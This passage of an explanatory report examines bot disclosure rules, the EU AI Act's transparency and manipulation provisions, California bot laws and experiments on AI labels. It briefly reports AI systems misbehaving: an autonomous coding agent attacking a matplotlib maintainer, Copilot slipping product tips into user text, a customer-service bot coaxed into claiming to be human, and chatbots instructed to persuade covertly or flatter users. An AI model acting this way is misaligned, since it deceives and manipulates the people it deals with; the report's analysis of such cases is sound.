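4. The group approves the bot only if the task is useful and harmless and has the community's support. Approval covers that task and no other.
5. The operator must answer complaints and repair any damage. Administrators can block a bot that malfunctions.

An approved bot normally also receives a "flag" that lets editors hide its changes from their lists of recent edits. Identifying bots therefore saves other editors time, as well as warning them that an edit is automated.

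Some open-source projects have adopted rules for AI-written code. The Linux kernel project, which develops the core of the Linux operating system, asks contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line that names the AI tool. It doesn't allow AI agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the contributor's right to submit the code, so a human has to sign and take responsibility. Gentoo, which distributes a version of Linux, has banned AI-generated contributions since 2024.

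| Community | Automation it accepts | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | Bots with approval for a stated task | The operator identified on the bot's page |
| Linux kernel | AI-assisted code that names the tool | The person who signs off the change |
| Matplotlib | AI-assisted code that a human understands | That human |
| Gentoo | No AI-generated contributions | Not applicable |

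MJ Rathbun would have failed under all four sets of rules because it had no identifiable human behind it. Wikipedia's rules would also have covered Copilot's tip, since the edit would have appeared under the bot's own name and approval to correct typos would not have extended to promoting an app. An approval rule like Wikipedia's would also give a project's members a say before a company switches on a feature such as GitHub's automatic reviewer.

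The rules do less about writing suggestions. A human could accept and sign a slanted suggestion without breaking the kernel's rules. The "Assisted-by" line at least lets people find every change a particular tool contributed to and look for a pattern. Wikipedia's bot procedure creates no such record when an editor pastes in a chatbot's paragraph by hand.

All of these rules depend partly on honesty. Gentoo's reviewers can't reliably recognise AI-written code, so its ban mainly stops people who are willing to obey it. Wikipedia's procedure is slow and may discourage someone with a small but useful bot. But a community that makes the responsible person easy to find doesn't have to recognise every piece of machine-written text, because it can refuse contributions that nobody will take responsibility for.

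### Bots that help by acting at random

A bot can also secretly influence a group and leave everyone better off, as Shirado and Christakis (2017) showed in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*. They placed people in networks of 20 positions and gave each group five minutes to solve a puzzle. Each player chose one of three colours, and the group succeeded when no two connected players had the same colour. Players could see only their immediate neighbours.

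Groups often get stuck on such puzzles because nobody can improve matters alone. In a smaller version with two colours, suppose four people stand in a line and have chosen red, blue, blue, red. The middle two clash. If the second person changes to red, she will clash with the first person instead, so she gains nothing, and the third person is in the same position. But if she changes anyway, the first person can switch to blue, which solves the puzzle with blue, red, blue, red.

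In some groups, three of the 20 players were bots. The most successful bots held the best-connected positions and picked a colour at random 10 percent of the time. Otherwise they chose whichever colour clashed least with their neighbours. They cut the median time to a solution by 55.6 percent, from about 232 seconds to 103. Bots that never acted at random, or did so 30 percent of the time, brought no comparable benefit. The successful bots also changed how the humans played with one another, so the benefit spread beyond the bots' neighbours.

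The players in the main experiment did not know that bots were present. A player who saw a neighbour make a senseless move might have judged it differently if she had known that the neighbour was a program and the move was deliberate, so the influence was covert by the working definition.

It still seems to have wronged no one. The players had agreed to take part in an experiment, they all wanted the same result, anyone could measure whether they had reached it, and a mistaken move wasted a few seconds. Collaborative projects seldom meet these conditions. GitHub thought its tips were helping developers. MJ Rathbun presented its speed improvement as a benefit to everyone who used matplotlib, but Shambaugh was thinking of the beginners who would lose a chance to learn. An operator's belief that everyone benefits is therefore a weak justification for secrecy, because the people affected may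 value something the operator hasn't measured.

A better way to introduce such a bot would be to adapt Wikipedia's procedure. Its operator would propose it openly, run a trial and publish the results, and the members would decide whether to allow it. If they agreed, a notice could explain that a few accounts occasionally make random moves, without identifying which ones. Bovens thinks this kind of general openness is not enough for nudges, but a group that has agreed to the method and can end it at any time is better protected than someone facing a nudge they never approved. People who join later would also need to see the notice and know whom to contact if the bot starts doing damage.

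## What the law requires to be disclosed and what it prohibits

Wikipedia and the Linux kernel project can set conditions for people who want to contribute, but a law also has to deal with operators who never agreed to any community's rules. Laws on automated influence treat it in three ways:

| Legal treatment | In the bicycle sale |
|---|---|
| Lawful without disclosure | The agent keeps the owner's lowest price to itself |
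| Lawful if disclosed | Software writes the messages |
| Unlawful even if disclosed | The agent invents a rival buyer |

The invented buyer belongs in the last row because the claim is false even if the man knows that software is making it. The same practice can belong in different rows in Europe and California, and its row may also depend on who runs the system. In the EU, the AI Act sets most of these rules, with disclosure duties in Article 50 and bans in Article 5.

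### The four elements of Article 50(1)

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with AI. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it to use under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain how the Commission interprets this duty. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

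The duty applies when four elements are present:

1. The system is an AI system. Out-of-office emails and rule-based quick replies don't count.
2. Its provider intends it to interact with people, so that information or actions pass in both directions. One question and one answer are enough, and the system may send the first message.
3. The interaction is direct. If a customer service employee uses AI to help write replies, the employee stands between the system and the customer, and the duty does not apply.
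4. The other party is a natural person, the legal term for a human being. Two agents exchanging data in the background fall outside the duty if no human is meant to see the result.

None of these elements requires the person to have chosen the system. The European Commission expressly includes agents that deal with people other than the one instructing them, for example to negotiate a contract or make a purchase. Article 50(1) therefore protects affected users as well as the provider's customers.

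Placing the duty on the provider also helps the bicycle buyer. The Act calls someone who uses an AI system under their own authority a deployer, but it exempts private individuals from a deployer's duties when their use is purely personal. A woman selling one used bicycle is probably exempt, but the company that supplies her agent must still make sure the agent identifies itself to every buyer.

A provider must disclose AI replies even if an employee could have stepped in. When a service mixes human and AI replies, the provider must disclose the AI ones unless a human, acting as the customer's main contact, has properly reviewed and sent them. The Zurich researchers' check for harmful content would probably not have removed this duty, since the AI still supplied the arguments.

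### Why the duty covers bots but not feeds

The European Commission lists social media bots and coding agents among the systems that must identify themselves. It leaves out recommender systems, spam filters, translation tools and autocompletion for text or code. A forum member can answer a bot's comment and get a reply that takes the answer into account, but someone scrolling through a feed has no such exchange with the software that orders the posts.

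This distinction is not sharp, because feeds also respond to what people click. The Commission requires an exchange with "a genuine conversational or responsive character" and evidently doesn't think clicks amount to one. The distinction also has little to do with how strongly a system influences people. In experiments by Jakesch, Williams-Ceci and their colleagues, suggested text shifted writers' attitudes. Yet Article 50(1) requires no notice for autocompletion, while it does require one for a cycling club's AI bot that chats with members about Sunday's route.

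Leaving out autocompletion makes some sense, since writers can already see that software is suggesting the words. Their readers can't see this, but the duty doesn't cover them because a person passed the text on to them. For the same reason, it doesn't cover a forum's readers when somebody posts a chatbot's answer there under his own name.

Article 50(4) separately requires deployers to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, or if the deployer is a private individual acting for purely personal reasons. Most AI-generated comments that people paste into forums by hand will therefore need no label.

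The AI Act does not require platforms that merely host AI-generated content to label it. The European Commission encourages them to preserve labels that others have added and to help people detect such content.

### What platforms must explain about ranking

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms that use recommender systems to describe the main parameters of those systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. The description must include the most important ranking criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have for changing the ranking. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them directly from the part of the page where the ranked items appear. Small companies are exempt, while the largest platforms must also offer at least one ranking that does not rely on profiling the user.

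The European Commission describes the ranking duties as complementary to Article 50(1). They require platforms to give a limited explanation of how their ranking works, which can appear in the terms and conditions, where few people will read it.

Article 27 also concerns how a ranking works more than what it produces. X could accurately explain that its algorithm favours posts likely to attract likes and replies. Readers would still not learn that the algorithm showed far fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed did, as Gauthier and colleagues found. Article 27 does not require a platform to make or publish that comparison.

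### Agents and the people they act for

The European Commission says that AI agents must disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. It reasons that people need to know who delegated authority to an agent and who is accountable for what it does. In the bicycle sale, "automated assistant for the owner" would probably cover both points, but "automated assistant" alone would omit whom the agent acts for.

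The duty to name the principal has a weaker legal basis than the duty to identify the software. Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission added the duty to name the principal in non-binding guidelines, so for now a reluctant provider could ignore it and argue in court that the guidelines go further than the Act. The addition is sensible, and a careful provider will follow it.

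It is also unclear how precisely an agent must identify its principal. A buyer may need to know only that the agent works for the seller, while Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib volunteer, needed a way to reach the person running the agent that attacked him. The Commission suggests that agents could carry verifiable electronic credentials, like those in the EU's digital identity wallets. These might let a platform trace an operator while keeping the operator's name private, but it is an open question whether that would satisfy the guidelines.

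Providers often can't predict whom their agents will meet, so the Commission says an agent should identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to deal with a human, including one who represents a company. This would not necessarily help Amazon in a dispute like the one with Perplexity, because a shopping agent that loads pages and places an order may never deal with an Amazon employee, and Article 50(1) gives websites no rights.

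The duty also does not cover purpose or method. The bicycle agent would not have to disclose that it had timed its offer to the man's fourth visit. EU data protection law may separately require the company to tell him that it uses a record of his visits, and Article 50 does not change that requirement.

### What counts as disclosure

People must receive the information clearly by the time of their first interaction with the system, in a form that people with disabilities can use. A chatbot can open the conversation by stating that it is AI, an emailed reply can have an AI label at the top, and a voice assistant can begin with a spoken notice. The European Commission also lists methods that are not enough by themselves:

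| Attempted disclosure | Problem |
|---|---|
| A notice only in the terms and conditions, a web address or the documentation | People don't see it where the interaction takes place |
| An invisible watermark or other machine-readable mark | People can't perceive it |
| The word "assistant" | It could describe a human |
| "Services on this website use AI" | It doesn't identify which replies come from AI |
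| "This system uses LLMs" | It names a technology without making clear that the other party is artificial |

The "bicycle assistant" that never mentions the seller would therefore fail on two counts, because its name is vague and it doesn't disclose that it works for the seller. Invisible marks still have a use, since Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to add machine-readable marks so that other software can detect the content.

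One prominent notice before the first exchange will usually be enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice, complaints handling, long emotional conversations or services that children use. It also wants notices to suit their context, because people who see too many start to ignore them.

A provider that gives a notice at the start must still ensure that the system discloses what it is whenever someone asks or seems confused about this. If a man asks the system how a bicycle felt on its last ride, he probably thinks he is writing to a cyclist, and the system should correct him even if he scrolled past a notice earlier.

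### When the artificial nature is obvious

No notice is necessary if it is obvious that the other party is an AI system. To rely on this exception, a provider has to consider who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside its target audience, and then what an average member of that wider group would notice, assuming they are reasonably well informed and attentive. The European Commission limits the exception to cases that leave "almost no doubt", and general awareness that chatbots exist is not enough.

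The exception is narrow. Examples that qualify include computer-controlled characters in a single-player game and an internal assistant for trained staff who know they are using AI. Helpdesk chatbots whose answers could pass for human ones do not qualify. If children or other vulnerable people are likely to use a system and may not recognise that it is AI, the provider can't rely on the exception, even if most adults would recognise it.

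The Commission also considers it obvious that a code review chatbot is an AI when only professional developers can use it. That would cover many company repositories, but not necessarily an open-source project that welcomes beginners. Shambaugh could tell what the matplotlib agent was from the crab and lobster emoji on its profile, but a newcomer who had never heard of OpenClaw could have taken them for decoration.

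A second exception covers systems that the law authorises to detect or investigate crime, such as an AI undercover agent. It does not cover services that the public can use to report crimes.

### What Article 5(1)(a) prohibits

An agent can identify itself and its principal and still break the law. The European Commission says that complying with Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not make the use of an AI system lawful.

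Article 5(1)(a) has banned certain manipulative and deceptive uses of AI since 2 February 2025. The Commission published draft guidelines on the bans two days later, as DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports, and issued the final version that July. The conditions are cumulative, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, so a practice that fails to meet one of them escapes the ban. Four elements matter most here, and the troubling version of the bicycle sale can be tested against each:

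1. Technique. The system uses a subliminal technique, such as images or sounds that people can't consciously perceive, or a purposefully manipulative or deceptive one. The invented rival buyer is a deceptive technique.
2. Material distortion. The technique has the aim or the effect of substantially changing someone's behaviour. The man buys at once when he would otherwise have waited.
3. Impaired decision. The technique appreciably weakens the person's ability to make an informed decision, and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The man can't sensibly judge the risk of waiting, because he believes in a buyer who doesn't exist.
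4. Significant harm. The decision causes significant harm to that person, to someone else or to a group, or is reasonably likely to. The man pays $345 instead of $270.

The sale clearly meets the first element and probably the next two, but a loss of $75 almost certainly does not count as significant harm. The relevant recital, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to "sufficiently important adverse impacts" on health or financial interests. The same agent's conduct could meet all four elements if it talked someone into putting their savings into a worthless investment.

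The fourth element includes harm to other people, so the victim need not be the person whose behaviour the system distorted. For example, if an agent deceived an employee into paying a false invoice, the employer would bear the loss.

### Intent and the ban

During the negotiations, the European Parliament extended the proposed ban beyond systems meant to change behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that it is now enough for a system to have the effect of changing behaviour in a harmful way. The European Commission's *Recital 29* adds that the provider or deployer need not have intended significant harm.

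If an agent learned by trial and error to make its offers late in the evening, its operator could not escape the ban simply by showing that nobody wanted to hurt tired buyers. The operator could still argue that the word "purposefully", which remains in the description of the banned techniques, requires a human plan. Under that reading, the ban would miss many of the systems that learn to manipulate by themselves. The Commission's guidelines do not require a human plan, but a court could read the word more strictly.

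Providers of general-purpose systems also have to anticipate harm. In its *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the European Commission gives the example of a chatbot that may use manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm. It expects the provider to take measures before releasing the chatbot, such as building in technical safeguards, restricting certain uses and giving people more control. A company that supplies selling agents therefore can't leave prevention entirely to the sellers who use them.

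### Lawful persuasion

The European Commission's guidelines distinguish manipulation from "lawful persuasion". Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists three signs that an AI system is engaged in lawful persuasion: it operates transparently, facilitates free and informed consent, and complies with the relevant laws. Personalised advertising is "not inherently manipulative", provided it doesn't use subliminal or deceptive techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes the same distinction in terms of transparency and respect for individual autonomy.

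Compliance with other laws is a weak test of whether persuasion is lawful, because it is partly circular. Consent is a more useful test, but it applies poorly to people affected by a system they aren't using themselves. A chatbot's user can agree to its terms, but someone looking for a bicycle never agreed to anything the seller's automated agent does.

The Commission relies mainly on transparency to distinguish persuasion from manipulation, so it has the same difficulty with open pressure as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum. If an automated agent truthfully announced that its offer expires in ten minutes because hurried buyers pay more, an authority would have to decide whether this openness makes the tactic persuasion or whether the deadline still impairs the buyer's decision.

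Disclosure can therefore lift the ban on some practices, such as invented reviews, but not on others, such as the false rival. Failing to label something can also be part of a banned practice. The European Commission notes that an unlabelled deepfake may count as a deceptive technique under Article 5(1)(a), as well as breaching the labelling duty. However, Privacy World points out that the ban is much narrower than the disclosure duties.

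### Small losses spread over many people

If the bicycle agent overcharges 100,000 buyers by $75 each, they lose $7.5 million in total, although no single buyer suffers significant harm. The ban mentions harm to groups, so an authority could try to add the losses together.

Two things count against that reading. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Parliament added the reference to groups to prevent discriminatory effects, which suggests it was concerned about people with something in common, not the total of unrelated losses. The European Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines. For a company, these can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

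Consumer law fills part of this gap. Recital 29 of the AI Act notes that unfair commercial practices causing financial harm to consumers are illegal whether or not a trader uses AI. An authority acting under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not have to show that anyone lost a large sum. If a company sold the 100,000 bicycles, inventing the rivals would be illegal even though the Act's ban did not apply. If 100,000 private owners sold them through the same agent, the authority would have to show that the company behind the agent was responsible as a trader.

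Consumer law does not cover influence where nobody is selling anything, as when a political campaign sways just enough voters to decide an election. None of the voters loses money or becomes ill, so the harm does not fit the recital's description well. The DSA requires the largest platforms, but not the operators who run accounts on them, to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate.

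The European Commission explains that anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority, even if they are not a customer of the company. The bicycle buyer could therefore complain, but he would first have to find out that the rival never existed, and a fine on the company would not return his $75.

### The exclusion for research

An experiment like the one in Zurich may fall outside the AI Act, which excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. As an example, the European Commission says that researchers testing whether people can tell an AI voice from a human one don't have to tell participants which is which. The Commission's guidelines on the Act's bans apply the same exclusion to research on how people respond to deceptive AI.

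A separate exclusion covers research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company that secretly tried out a new sales agent on a public marketplace could not rely on this exclusion. It would also fail the requirement of a solely scientific purpose if it meant to sell the agent afterwards.

The Zurich researchers have a better claim to the scientific exclusion because they built their system for the experiment and apparently had no commercial use for it. But they built it on commercial language models that had been on the market for some time, and it is unclear whether such a system counts as "specifically developed" for research. If it does, the Act would neither have required a label on the accounts nor prohibited their posts.

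The European Commission says that even excluded research should follow recognised ethical standards and data protection law. The Zurich system guessed people's ethnicity and political orientation from their posts, and EU law gives both kinds of data special protection. Legislators could close this gap without stopping such studies by making the exclusion depend on participants' general consent.

### California's bot law and the attempt to widen it

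California adopted a bot law in 2018, and it has applied since July 2019. It is much narrower than Article 50(1). According to the summary in LegiScan's *AB 410* (2025), a person breaks it by using a bot to communicate online with someone in California if they:

- intend to mislead the other person about the bot's artificial identity
- do so in order to deceive that person knowingly about the content of the message
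- want to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote.

All of these conditions must be met, and disclosing that the account is a bot removes liability under this law. Suppose the bicycle agent poses as the owner but tells the truth about the bicycle. In the EU, its provider would breach Article 50(1). In California, the owner would probably not be liable, because she has not deceived anyone about the content. The California law would also not cover the Zurich accounts, since they were neither selling anything nor seeking votes. Intent is another obstacle to liability when an agent chooses its own words and the person using it never reads them.

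In February 2025, Assembly Member Lori Wilson introduced AB 410 to remove most of these limits. Under the bill, anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously, for any purpose, would have had to make sure that it disclosed its nature in its first message, answered truthfully if asked, and never tried to mislead people about being a bot. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) justifies the duty to answer truthfully by citing a test of a customer service bot from the company Bland AI. The bot's instructions were to disclose that it was AI, but testers easily got it to claim to be human.

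The Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 votes to 2, and Microsoft supported the bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee held it on 29 August 2025 (CalMatters, *AB 410*, 2025), and it went no further before the two-year session ended. An analysis for the committee had listed unknown but potentially significant costs to the courts, but the legislative record includes no reason for the decision.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609, a narrower bill, on 28 September 2026, and it should take effect on 1 January 2027. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), a large business may not present a customer service chatbot as human. It must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would probably be misled. During business hours, it must make a good-faith effort to connect customers who ask for a human to one within 15 minutes, or give them an appointment within one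 business day.

| | Bot law (2018) | AB 410 | AB 1609 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it binds | Anyone using a bot | Anyone using a bot that communicates autonomously | Businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| What it covers | Deception about sales or votes | Any conversation | Customer service |
| Intent to mislead | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Penalty | None stated in the law itself | $1,000 per violation | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 per violation |
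| Outcome | In force | Failed | Signed |

The legislature narrowed AB 1609 before passing it. An earlier version, recorded in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), would have applied to any operator of a customer service chatbot available in the state and required a complaints process for customers who could not reach a human. The final law leaves enforcement to public prosecutors and gives customers no right to sue under it.

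Article 50(1), however, does not guarantee access to a human. Telling a customer that she is talking to software doesn't help her much if the software keeps refusing a refund. The law that does guarantee a human protects the customers of large companies, but probably not someone who deals with another person's agent. A company that hosts the bicycle owner's agent may earn far more than $500 million, but the agent is selling her bicycle, not answering questions about the company's own service.

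California also requires companion chatbots, which are designed to meet users' social needs, to disclose that they are artificial. According to O'Melveny, that law excludes bots used only for customer service. The state's separate rules for deceptive sales and election bots, companion chatbots and large companies' helpdesks do not cover an undisclosed automated account that argues about politics in a forum without seeking votes, though Article 50(1) would normally cover it.

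### Six cases under these rules

Two of the cases from GitHub are hard to classify. Copilot itself inserted the product tip into Zach Manson's description, which suggests a direct interaction with the people who read it, but the description was not part of a conversation with them. EU consumer law on disguised advertising may not apply either, because programmers at work are usually not consumers.

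It is hard to determine who counts as the provider of the agent that attacked Shambaugh. The Act's open-source exemption does not cover systems subject to Article 50, but it does cover developers of open-source components that are not AI systems by themselves. OpenClaw needs a language model to work, so its developers could argue that they supply only a component. The duty might then fall on the anonymous operator who assembled the agent, if a hobbyist can count as putting a system into service under their own name.

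The table shows how the rules as they stand in December 2026 apply to each system, assuming it reached people in both the EU and California. It includes AB 1609 as if it were already in effect.

| Case | EU disclosure duty | Ban in Article 5(1)(a) | California | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich accounts | Uncertain: identity and principal, unless the research exclusion applies | Uncertain: the exclusion may apply, and significant harm is hard to show | No duty, because there was no sale or vote | Lawful if disclosed, or outside the AI Act |
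| Ranked feed | Main ranking parameters under DSA Article 27, nothing under Article 50(1) | Unlikely without a banned technique and significant harm | No duty under the bot laws | Lawful if the platform explains its ranking |
| Automated negotiator | Identity, and also the principal if courts accept the guidelines | Applies only if a banned technique causes significant harm | Bot law applies if it hides its identity to deceive buyers | Lawful if disclosed, but a trader's lies are unlawful anyway |
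| Copilot's tips | Uncertain: readers may not have interacted with Copilot directly | Unlikely, because the harm was slight | Unlikely, because intent to mislead is hard to show | Uncertain |
| Matplotlib agent | Identity and principal, but it is uncertain who the provider is | Uncertain: it could depend on psychological harm | No duty, because there was no sale or vote | Lawful if disclosed, though other laws may cover the attack |
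| Writing suggestion | None for autocompletion | Unlikely, even if the suggestions are slanted | No duty under the bot laws | Lawful without disclosure |

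## Whether disclosure works

Disclosure laws are based on the assumption that people benefit from knowing they are dealing with software. Whether they do depends on the aim of the disclosure. One aim may be to give people information they are owed. The man buying a bicycle has a claim to know that software is answering him, even if he would pay the same price either way. Another may be to change how people respond, for example by making them more careful. A third may be to deter operators, who might give up a practice if they had to admit to it.

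Disclosure can have several aims, and evidence that it fails at one need not count against the others. A label that changes nobody's opinion can still give people information they had a right to. A rule requiring honest labels on reviews may end fake reviews because operators stop posting them, even if readers never learn to resist them. Most experiments measure only how people respond to disclosure.

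### Labels on arguments

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written every message. Some participants read that the author was an expert AI model, others read that it was a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. All participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

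The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The AI label made a difference of 0.11 points compared with no label (95 percent interval from −1.73 to 1.96). Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6 percent believed it. Without a label, 39 percent thought a human had written the message and about 30 percent were unsure. The label therefore corrected or informed many readers but did not make them harder to persuade.

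An AI label can have little effect on readers who already assume that an AI wrote the message, so the comparison with unlabelled messages may understate the label's effect. Comparing the AI label with a human label avoids this problem. Messages labelled as AI-written raised support by 1.04 points less than those labelled as human-written, with an interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. The AI label may slightly reduce the messages' effect, but most of the shift in support would remain.

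Labels can also change what people think of a text without changing whether they agree with it. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. A note that ChatGPT had generated the article lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and made readers less interested in the policy, but it did not detectably change their support. This may explain some of the conflicting results in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research. In one experiment it describes, people rated arguments with an AI label less persuasive than the same arguments with a human label, but people can be persuaded by an argument they rate as unpersuasive.

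In the newest test, in July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk with a live chatbot that represented a campaign for one of 60 policies (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*). Opinions moved 12.6 points toward the campaign's position without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent label modelled on the EU's design. The label gave people almost no new information, because 98 to 99 percent of participants in every group knew they had been talking with an AI. A label might inform more people in a feed, where they have less reason to suspect an AI.

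### Labels on sellers and partners

Labels have had much larger effects on sales and cooperation. In a field experiment reported in *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019), chatbots or human workers made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation that the caller was a chatbot cut purchases by more than 79.7 percent.

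*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) tested cooperation with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each is tempted to let the other cooperate alone. The 698 participants played at least 50 rounds with a human or a bot. About half were told correctly which it was and the rest were told the opposite, which separates the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of what participants were told.

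Participants cooperated in 46 percent of rounds with bots and 41 percent with humans. But they cooperated less with any partner they believed to be a bot, and for actual bots this drop of about ten percentage points cancelled the advantage. The drop persisted over fifty rounds. Another 190 participants read that people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this barely changed their behavior.

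Readers can judge the arguments for paying student athletes regardless of who wrote them. Cooperation depends more on who the partner is, because each player has to guess what the other will do next and may feel obliged to return a favour. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of such experiments, treats responding to a partner's actions and feeling obliged to reciprocate as separate parts of cooperation. People can respond to a bot's actions without feeling that they owe it anything. Telephone customers also rely on the seller's knowledge and goodwill. In the sales experiment, customers who were told that the seller was a chatbot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its sales without disclosure suggest that it was competent.

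Customers can also end a sales call, while participants in the persuasion experiments had agreed to read the message or complete a conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that their design cannot show whether a label would stop people from talking to a campaign's chatbot at all. Labels may therefore protect people from AI persuasion more than these experiments suggest, by letting them avoid it.

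Lower sales do not show whether disclosure helped or harmed the customers. The calls offered loan renewals, and a customer who hung up might have avoided an expensive debt or missed a good loan. Disclosure may also reduce sales less now than it did in 2019, because the drop in the experiment was smaller among customers with experience of AI.

A trial by a company that sells such agents suggests the same. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, compared his company's agent with human staff on 20 shopping and service websites. The agent introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant. Among visitors who wrote to it, 11.26 percent went on to buy, book or make a serious enquiry, compared with 11.20 percent of those who wrote to the staff. But the trial did not randomise the label, and these rates leave out any visitors who saw "AI" and never wrote.

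### Revealing the aim and the method

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave a third group more information by showing them the chatbot's instructions before the conversation. The instructions told the chatbot what position to argue for, how to persuade participants, and not to reveal that goal. The chatbot had no information about which disclosure a participant had seen, so it behaved the same way for every group.

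*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that exposes manipulation during a conversation. The 488 American participants asked an agent for advice on subjects such as managing money, and it secretly steered them toward a harmful view, for example that they should take high risks. After the agent's third reply, about half of them saw a warning that the agent could be manipulative. Tags then marked each reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on a tagged reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic and explained which hidden incentive it might serve.

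*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the closest test in a shopping setting. Participants chose an e-book with the help of a chatbot instructed to promote a randomly selected fifth of the catalogue. One group received a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book.

| Experiment | What the disclosure revealed | Result without it | Result with it |
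|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The campaign's aim and the chatbot's instructions | Opinions moved 13.1 points (AI label only) | 6.3 points |
| Smith and colleagues | Manipulative tactics and hidden incentives | Beliefs moved 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Salvi and colleagues | Which books the chatbot was promoting | 61.2% chose a promoted book | 55.5% |

The first two experiments compare people who knew what an agent was trying to do with people who faced the same agent without knowing. The trial by Sabour and colleagues lacked this comparison. Both experiments suggest that people can resist an influence they know about, though not completely. Disclosure hasn't failed just because some influence remains, since a campaign may have good arguments and people should be free to accept them.

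There are reasons to doubt the figure of 3.3 points. Participants rated their beliefs immediately after an interface had repeatedly called the agent manipulative, so some may have been reluctant to admit that the agent had swayed them. Even with the warnings, 40.5 percent of their messages to the agent showed no resistance. They also questioned the agent's motives about one-sixth as often as they disputed what it said.

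The bookshop result is less discouraging than it looks. The difference of 5.7 percentage points is not statistically significant, but the reported standard errors imply that the data are also compatible with a reduction of up to about 12 points. The researchers also chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the others, and a reader who saw the label and still chose one had not necessarily made a mistake.

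But many participants apparently never took in the warning. Only 35.1 percent of the products that the warned group named as promoted had been promoted, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero. When the researchers later explained the promotion in full, the share of the warned group who preferred keeping their book to taking a dollar in cash fell by 5 percentage points, about as much as among people who had received no warning.

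*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A stronger banner, which warned that it might agree with people even when they were wrong, made participants trust it less, but they remained about as convinced that they were in the right and no more willing to repair the relationship. The intervals include effects slightly larger than 0.15 standard deviations, the smallest the researchers had considered worth detecting, so the warning may have reduced the chatbot's influence slightly.

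The difference may lie in how much people can do with the information. Someone who learns that a campaign's chatbot must argue for a policy knows which way to correct for it. But someone warned that a chatbot "may agree with you even when you are wrong" still doesn't know whether they are wrong this time. The warnings about biased writing assistants also failed in the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues.

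Defaults can also influence people who have been told about them. In *Warning: You are about to be nudged*, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) told people about the default options in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that records which medical treatments a person would want if too ill to decide. The defaults still influenced their choices. In *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, Bruns and colleagues (2018) set a default contribution to reducing carbon emissions and told some participants that the default might influence them, what it was for, or both. None of these notices significantly weakened the default's effect.

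This suggests that defaults can be used openly and still work, but that a notice alone does little to protect a buyer. Buyers might resist more if the notice disclosed that a seller had preselected delivery to make money, a less appealing purpose than cutting emissions. If they didn't, requiring the box to start unchecked would protect them better than a notice.

### How disclosure can backfire

People stop noticing warnings they see all the time. Smith and colleagues cite research on how quickly people get used to security warnings, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that their own disclosure might weaken with repetition. Both teams studied single conversations, so they measured only the effect of a new notice. One remedy is to interrupt people rarely. In interviews about an early version of their interface, Smith and colleagues found that people hardly used a panel that was always on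 screen. The team replaced it with one compulsory notice and details that people could choose to open.

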